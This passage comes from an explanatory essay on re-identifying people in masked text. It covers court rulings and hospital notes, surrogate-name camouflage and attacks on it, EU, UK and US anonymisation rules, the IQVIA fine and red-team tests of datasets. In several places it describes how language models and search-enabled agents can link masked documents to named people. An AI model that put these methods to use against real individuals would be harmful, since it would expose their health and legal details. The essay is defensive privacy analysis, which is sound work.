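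Ochs and Habernal object that no masking could have protected these people, because newspapers had already printed their names. That is true, but the match can still do harm, since a ruling may contain far more about someone's health or family than a newspaper does.

The way the researchers built the collection is a more serious problem. They chose rulings whose subjects they had already identified, then searched for more articles using what they had learned, including the person's name. As a result, around 700 of the 1,700 articles were about the right cases. A real adversary would have to find those articles among everything that Swiss newspapers print. The five successes out of seven show that GPT-4 could connect facts scattered over several articles, but they don't measure how often an adversary could find the articles.

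Nyffenegger and colleagues could not afford to search the full newspaper archive. They warn that doing so might, in the worst case, identify people on a large scale, and that the risk will grow as models gain access to search and other tools. Agents with web search now do much of that searching.

Convicted people in Switzerland already face the consequences of re-identification, even without AI. Over about a decade, the authorities registered at least 18 name-change requests from convicts who had been identified. Nyffenegger and colleagues link these cases to careless media coverage.

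### False names as camouflage

Masking software always misses something, and a real name is easy to spot among placeholders. Some hospitals and researchers therefore replace each identifier with a realistic false one, a method known as "hiding in plain sight". Farrow's note might begin:

> Nora Pell, a 58-year-old librarian from Ashby, came to St Clement's Hospital on 9 May 2023 after falling from the organ loft during a rehearsal.

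If the software replaces the names in a note with invented ones but misses one, a reader can't easily tell that the missed name is real. In 2020, Carrell and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out the real identifiers that software had missed in clinical notes. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of such identifiers stay hidden from human readers.

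Fake identifiers hide the missed real ones less well from a program than from a human reader. In an earlier test, Carrell and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained software to imitate the hospital's masking tool. Identifiers that the imitation missed were likely to be ones that the original had missed too. The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68%), but also mistook 191 fake ones for real. About half of the suspected identifiers were therefore real, which would be enough for an adversary who can check them against another source.

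Osborne and colleagues also point out that using the same false name for a person throughout a record, as most programs do to make the text more realistic, can reveal a real name the program missed. If a long record mentions Nora Pell 30 times and Edda Farrow once, a reader may guess that Farrow is the real name and that everything in the record about Pell describes her. Changing the false name at each mention would hide the missed name better, but doctors and researchers would find it hard to follow who was who.

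In all these attacks, the adversary looks for names that the software failed to replace. The software leaves the details about falls, illnesses and families unchanged, so a false name doesn't stop the churchgoer from using them to identify the person.

### German discharge letters with invented names

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested false names and placeholders on 400 German hospital discharge letters, the Enron emails, court judgments, news and other texts. They ran 13 detection programs and replaced everything that any of them flagged. In the letters, this left one of 2,800 mentions of people's names in place, but it also altered about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers.

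In the court judgments, the programs caught 99.6% of the words in people's names, but at least one name remained in 47 of the 1,268 judgments. 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of a type the programs were supposed to replace.

The researchers then tried three attacks, each with different background knowledge. In the first, the adversary had a public list of name frequencies and tried to match common false names to common real ones. This attack identified nobody in any of the four collections.

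The second adversary had other documents about the same people and compared the words around each name. In the unmasked emails, this method ranked the right person first among 3,697 candidates in 72% of cases. After replacement, the success rate fell to 0.9% for an untrained program and 3.9% for one trained on labelled examples. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detection programs had flagged, the number of real names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained program's success rate rose to 5.1%. Maier (2026), in a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that "the leak is the identifier you failed to find" and that data holders should spend their money on better detection.

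The third adversary had a shortlist of ten names and asked gpt-oss-120b which one belonged in a marked place. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Texts | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|
| News and other genres, widely copied online | 63% | 29% |
| Court judgments, public | 34% | 11% |
| Discharge letters, restricted access | 12% | 8.5% |

Maier and colleagues think that the model had memorized the public texts, which would support Ochs and Habernal. A placeholder lets it recall the original name, while a false name seems to mislead it. This protection is fragile because anyone who knows that the names are false can replace them with placeholders. When the researchers did this, the results matched the placeholder version of every judgment and news text character for character.

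The low rates for the discharge letters mainly reflect how the researchers designed the test. They received the hospital's letters already de-identified, so they inserted invented names and tested whether an adversary could recover them. Background knowledge about a real patient could not connect that patient to an invented name. The test also limited the matching attack, which found the right person in under 3% of cases even when all the inserted names were visible. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so the attack had no second document to compare it with.

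The researchers also deliberately left dates unchanged in the test, although dates made up 85% of the words marked as identifiers in the letters. The hospital clinician in Grouin's experiment identified two patients with the help of dates that the software had missed. Maier and colleagues say that anyone who releases such letters would need to shift the dates.

In the blog post, Maier writes that the replacement of identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe" when enough detection programs work together. The results support this for finding names in letters of this type, but not for an adversary who reads about a patient's unusual accident and searches the web for it, because none of the three attacks did that.

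### Why the decisive test is hard to run

A decisive test would need private documents about real people, an adversary with realistic knowledge, and someone who knows the right answers. Ochs and Habernal explain why researchers rarely have all three. Public collections of medical notes no longer contain real names, so nobody outside the hospital can check a guess. Other public texts may be in a model's training data.

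Invented documents avoid both problems but introduce two opposing errors, and nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. If one AI model writes the documents and another attacks them, both may favour the same common names, which makes the attack look better than it is. Real lives also contain connections between details that an invented patient may lack, and an adversary who relies on those connections will do worse in the test than in a real hospital.

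Companies and public institutions hold most private documents. A hospital may require researchers to work on its computers and may limit what they publish, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 review, describes the secure data environments that the UK uses for health research and says that the remaining risk in de-identified text is still hard to quantify.

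Ochs and Habernal asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents instead. They planned to mask the documents, attack them, and publish only the method and overall statistics. The board refused, saying that a public institution could not legally use leaked personal data without the consent of the people in it, that a published attack might expose people in texts already released, and that invented data might be enough. Ochs and Habernal accept that the legal obstacle is real. But they argue that computer security researchers routinely publish attacks so that others can build better defences, and that withholding them would let organisations go on releasing badly protected text. They now propose that researchers first define mathematically what an adversary can access and do, although they don't offer such a model.

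Data holders can partly avoid this problem by checking the guesses themselves. The Swiss court did this for the masked rulings, and a former programme co-chair did it for the peer reviews, so the answers did not have to be made public. If the Swiss court repeated its test with a current AI agent that can search the web, the result would be far more informative than the 2023 result, in which models found a single name.

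That design suits documents that the public can already read in masked form. Holm Street Hospital would find it harder to test Farrow's note before release. It could run a downloadable model on its own computers, but that wouldn't show what the strongest commercial models can do. To test those, it would have to send the masked note to the company that runs the model, and the agent would pass phrases from the note to a search engine. Both disclosures are safe only if the masking works, which the hospital would not yet know.

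## Which adversary should data holders and regulators plan for?

Holm Street Hospital can't measure in advance how likely someone is to identify Edda Farrow from her masked note, so it has to decide whom to guard against. It could plan for the worst case, an adversary who knows everything useful and may even hold the original note, or for the people who might realistically get hold of the masked one and try to identify her. EU regulators leaned towards the worst case in 2014 and have since moved some way towards the realistic approach.

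### Planning for the worst

Data holders know very little about what other people know. The insurance commission in Massachusetts, for example, didn't foresee that a voter list could help identify its patients. Oversights like this lead data holders to underestimate the risk, because any source they overlook can only help the adversary.

A release is also permanent. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but Holm Street can't change the facts of Farrow's accident. Once strangers have copied her note, its masking has to withstand any re-identification tools developed over the next few decades. AI models are improving so quickly that even a careful estimate of the risk may be out of date within a year.

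An adversary who can investigate thousands of people with little effort doesn't need a particular interest in any of them, including Farrow. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) caution against counting on a lack of motivation. Motives are hard to assess and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident. The churchgoer, for example, might come across the note while reading about wrist injuries.

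Organisations can also combine what they know. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that records without names often remain identifiable because organisations share, compare and add to them.

### Planning for realistic risks

Hardly any useful text would pass a test against a worst-case adversary, who has the original documents and can match even heavily masked text to them by its meaning. A hospital that planned for this adversary would have to stop sharing notes, and a court would have to stop publishing readable judgments.

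Patients might not benefit from such a strict standard. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a commentary on the EU rules, argues that if the law makes anonymisation too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. If Holm Street had the same legal duties however well it masked a note, it would have less reason to pay for careful masking.

Planning for the worst case can also misdirect effort. An access log will restrain a clerk who has the originals better than making the masked text vaguer will, while an acquaintance such as the churchgoer doesn't need the originals to re-identify someone.

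Much of this disagreement depends on whether a data holder can predict who will get the text. Holm Street can predict this fairly well for a locked reading room but hardly at all for a website.

### The EU test and the 2014 opinion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to data about people who are identified or identifiable. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, a data holder has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by itself or by another person. It also has to take cost, time and technology into account.

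As the EDPB explains, the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count a means under this phrase if using it would be impossible, be illegal or take disproportionate effort, so that the chance of identification is insignificant in practice. The chance doesn't have to be zero. Li spent a few minutes and a few cents on each interview, which most data holders couldn't call disproportionate.

The EU's data protection authorities have given different answers about how much knowledge to assume. According to NAV, their 2007 opinion treated anonymity as a matter of the data and its surroundings, so a well-guarded archive could help to make a masked copy anonymous. Their 2014 opinion set three tests instead:

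- Singling out: can someone isolate one person's records?
- Linkability: can someone connect two records about the same person or group?
- Inference: can someone confidently deduce one detail about a person from other details?

Under the 2014 opinion, if a data holder masked part of a dataset, passed it on and kept the originals, the masked part was still personal data. In effect, every recipient had to treat the masked data as if they also had the originals, even if they would never see them.

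Weitzenboeck and colleagues used the widower's judgment to show how this affects text. Their first masked version still revealed that he had more than one child and was probably British. NAV suggests that these details alone are probably not enough to single him out. But to pass the linkability test as well, they had to remove nearly every meaningful word.

The alternative was to delete the original, but a hospital can't erase a patient's record each time it shares a copy, and other laws often forbid erasing it. Weitzenboeck and colleagues therefore prefer the risk-based approach, which they consider more consistent with the purposes of the GDPR. Before the 2026 draft, NAV advised treating masked text as personal data for as long as the original exists.

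Their example is a good argument against the linkability test in its 2014 form, but it doesn't prove that the readable version of the judgment is safe. A friend who remembers a widower's long fight over this benefit might recognise him without searching any archive.

### Whose knowledge counts

The Court of Justice addressed this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders affected by the collapse of Banco Popular Español. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, the SRB passed the comments to Deloitte without mentioning this in its privacy statement. The comments were pseudonymised, meaning that codes replaced names and the SRB kept the key.

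The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, argued that pseudonymised data is always personal because someone holds the key. The Court disagreed, as Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data* explains. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the shareholders.

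The SRB should still have told the shareholders about Deloitte, because the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were. Farrow's note would also remain personal data for Holm Street, which would have to tell patients about a research partner even if the partner could not identify anyone.

The EDPB describes two situations in which the notes can be personal data even if a partner can't identify the patients itself. If the partner only analyses the notes on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's knowledge counts in assessing whether patients are identifiable. If the partner is likely to pass the notes to someone who may be able to identify patients, the notes are personal data for the partner too.

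The ruling removes the automatic assumption that every recipient knows what the sender knows. But the text itself can also identify someone. A shareholder who described their job and family in a comment might be recognisable to anyone with a search engine, even without the SRB's key.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. They will replace the 2014 opinion once they are final (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The consultation closed on 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

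Under the draft, data can be anonymous even if the original still exists. The EDPB keeps three criteria, now called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, the data holder has to examine whether somebody could actually identify a person. Farrow's note fails No Record Isolation if it is the only one that mentions an organ loft, but the data holder still has to make that examination before deciding whether the note is anonymous.

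The EDPB also combines the two kinds of planning. A data holder can begin with a "simplified approach", which ignores differences in what people know and can get. If the data passes, the data holder doesn't have to guess about adversaries, and if it fails, they can switch to a "contextual approach" and ask who could really use the re-identification method that worked.

The possible adversaries include dishonest employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, but a data holder needn't consider all of them every time. The choice depends partly on the audience. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court took into account that investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person, would read it.

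Under the draft, data holders can generally assume that people will obey the law unless there is concrete evidence that they won't. They can rely less on a contractual promise not to identify anyone, which should only supplement technical protection.

One of the EDPB's examples shows how an adversary could realistically obtain the originals. A media company wants to share masked information with a public authority and keep the originals on servers with outdated security. The authority wouldn't break into the servers, so the information is anonymous for the authority. But hackers could intercept the shared information and steal the originals, so it isn't anonymous for them. The company decides to improve its security and repeat the assessment. A hospital in the same position would make its masked notes safer by protecting the originals, even if it left the masked text unchanged.

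Under the draft, one identifiable patient makes a whole collection personal data, unless the data holder handles that patient's record separately. If Farrow's is the only recognisable note among 400, Holm Street could hold it back and assess the other 399. The EDPB also recommends reassessing the risk periodically, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people.

### The proposed change to the definition

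The European Commission wanted to reform how the law treats pseudonymised data, and in November 2025 it proposed a new definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft that circulated among member states in February 2026 removed the definition.

A September compromise draft left the general definition of personal data unchanged but stated that pseudonymised data isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). In October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating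 stance*).

The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament before any of this becomes law, so as of December 2026 data holders have to work with the existing definition, the SRB ruling and draft guidelines.

### British, American and numerical tests

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asks data holders to imagine a "motivated intruder" who starts with no knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more, but doesn't hack computers or commit burglary.

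Such an intruder wouldn't have Farrow's original note. But if the masked note revealed that she lives in Wexcombe, the intruder could go there and ask who had fallen from an organ loft. The churchgoer could then identify Farrow from memory, even if she had never read the note. AI models have also changed what a competent person can do, and the testers who attacked the Alphabet search records already used them.

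To de-identify a patient's note under HIPAA, a US hospital can remove 18 listed details or ask an expert to assess the risk. The list permits ages under 90 and doesn't name occupation, so "aged 61, church organist" might stay in the note unless the hospital knows it would identify the patient. An expert must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient by combining the note with other reasonably available information. US regulators set no number for "very small".

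The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada suggest limiting the risk of re-identification to 0.09, or one in eleven, for clinical reports that they publish. Antoniou and colleagues report a limit of 0.33 for a highly trusted recipient.

In the earlier example of the wrist-fracture notes, an adversary who knew that Farrow was in the collection had a 25% chance of picking her note, and one who didn't had a 1.25% chance. With a risk limit of 9%, Holm Street could publish the notes if it planned for the second adversary, but not if it planned for the first. Data holders and regulators therefore can't use a threshold to decide which adversary to plan for, because they have to choose one before they can calculate the risk.

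### IQVIA's million patients

IQVIA, a company that analyses health data, relied on a risk score in Italy. It had built a database on about one million patients of 800 family doctors and used it for studies, some commissioned by drug companies. On 23 September 2026 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €7 million. According to the official summary, the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the data wasn't anonymous, although IQVIA had claimed it was.

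Each patient kept the same code for years. The code was meaningless in itself, but it linked the patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations, along with year of birth, sex and location. The Garante found that this made it possible to single out patients and potentially identify them by reasonable means. It didn't need an actual case of identification to reach this finding, and the summary mentions none.

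It was a mistake to assume that an adversary would know only a few basic facts about a patient. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that IQVIA cited a k-anonymity assessment with a final risk value of 3, which IQVIA called low. The Garante objected that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes. An employer who remembers when a worker had an operation and two vaccinations may know the facts that such a score leaves out. If the 3 meant that at least three patients shared each combination of the attributes it covered, the risk was one in three, which is suitable only for a highly trusted recipient.

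IQVIA also relied on the SRB ruling, claiming to be a recipient that couldn't identify anyone. The Garante rejected this because IQVIA had designed the whole process. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, reports that IQVIA commissioned the add-on that extracted the records and paid for the doctors' software. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment of collection, when the records still had names.

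The database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, or 0.3% of the total. Hennis reports that doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields, which the add-on didn't clean and IQVIA hadn't checked. For about 3,080 of these patients, the database included health information as well, so an adversary would have needed no background knowledge.

IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). The French regulator had fined another company in the group €5 million in May. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that the French case mainly concerned safeguards for two health databases the regulator had authorised.

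### Three releases of one note

Suppose Holm Street wants to publish its 400 fracture notes from March 2024 on its website, share them with a research institute, and use them to train its staff. It has masked the same six kinds of detail in every note.

| | Public website | Research partner | Inside the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main adversaries | Acquaintances, journalists, strangers with AI agents | Researchers who recognise a patient, thieves | Curious staff with access to records |
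| Candidate set | About 600,000 people in the area | The 400 patients, without a list of names | The 400 patients, with their names on file |
| Main protection | The wording of the notes | Controlled access, then the wording | Permissions and access logs |

On the website, masking the hospital's name achieves nothing, because readers know whose website it is. By the earlier estimate, the description of Farrow would fit only two or three other women in the area. The hospital can't choose its readers or withdraw their copies, so it should plan for well-informed adversaries, including people who know Farrow. It would have to cut the note to something like this:

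> PATIENT came to HOSPITAL after a fall. An X-ray showed a broken left wrist. PATIENT went home the next morning.

If 60 of the 400 notes fit this description, a colleague who knows that Farrow is among them has a 1 in 60 chance of picking hers, or about 0.017, which is well below 0.09. But the note is now useless for studying how musicians get hurt, and the hospital might do better to publish a table of injuries, perhaps with differential privacy.

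The research partner needs the detail about the organ loft, and Holm Street can leave it in the notes if it controls who reads them. Researchers could work on a computer that doesn't allow downloads or web searches, and have no access to the hospital's archive. The contract should forbid attempts to identify patients, but the hospital shouldn't rely on that alone.

A researcher might still recognise somebody by accident. Health-data statisticians sometimes estimate this chance by assuming that each person knows about 150 others. If 400 of the area's 600,000 residents are in the collection, the chance that a local researcher knows at least one of them is

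1 − (1 − 400/600,000)^150 ≈ 9.5%

For a team of 12 with no acquaintances in common, the chance that at least one member knows a patient is about 70%. That member might not recognise the patient's note, but a detail like a fall from an organ loft makes recognition easy. A team in a distant city would be much less likely to include someone who knows a patient, so the choice of partner may protect Farrow more than another round of masking.

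The EDPB gives an example of a research institute that locks away a table of patient data after deleting the originals. To re-identify a patient, an acquaintance would need to know that the patient was in the table, and the institute considers it extremely unlikely that anyone with that knowledge would receive a leaked copy. That reasoning is weaker for Farrow's note, because an acquaintance who knows about the accident could infer that she is in the collection. Holm Street would be wise to treat the notes as personal data even if a lawyer could argue that they are anonymous for the partner.

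The hospital should also store the originals separately from the shared notes. Suppose each system has a 2% chance of a break-in over five years. If both collections are on one system, the chance that a thief gets both is 2%. If they are on two systems with independent risks, the chance is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Break-ins are rarely independent, since the same stolen password may open both systems. The hospital would therefore also need separate accounts and administrators.

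Inside the hospital, the adversary with the originals is an ordinary employee, who may be able to find Farrow's record with a single search for "organ loft". Masking can't stop this, although it keeps trainees from seeing names they don't need. The useful controls are limits on who can open which records, access logs that someone reviews, and a rule against storing new test results beside the training notes. The notes remain personal data for the hospital throughout.

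### Attacking the data before release

Holm Street could check its judgement by asking colleagues to try to identify the patients. Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Privacy to the Test*, borrowed this method from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system and a "blue team" defends it. They tried it on data from their own study of 12 privacy experts recruited through a freelancing website. The data included the experts' backgrounds and answers to communication tasks.

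The blue team first replaced only the participants' codewords with random numbers. One attacker then repeated the recruitment search on the freelancing website and looked for people with unusual characteristics. She identified four of the 12 participants by name. Their public profiles listed the study as work experience, which confirmed the matches. She could link their names to their ages, education and performance in the study, which they had not made public.

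The blue team replaced countries with broader regions, reported background details only as group summaries and separated them from the answers. A second attacker received the new version and some hints about what had worked before. He named two participants in about eight hours because an accompanying file still showed countries of residence. He tried to match writing styles and infer time zones from participation times, but couldn't link either person to their answers with certainty.

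The blue team then removed the dates, times and remaining countries. It kept the name of the freelancing website because readers need it to judge how the researchers found their experts. Jansen and colleagues do not describe a third attack, so the final version relies on their judgement that the known routes to re-identification are closed. They acknowledge that a red team can miss routes and that its success depends on its members' creativity and persistence.

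The method is practical for a hospital because it needs only one attacker and one defender. Holm Street would have to match the attacker to the release. For the website, it could use someone with a search engine and someone who lives in Wexcombe. For the research partner, it could put a colleague in the partner's reading room under the same restrictions. In a test inside the hospital, the attacker should have a clerk's normal access to records. NAV's *Evaluating the risk of sharing a de-identified text* points out that people have to repeat such attacks each time the masking software changes.
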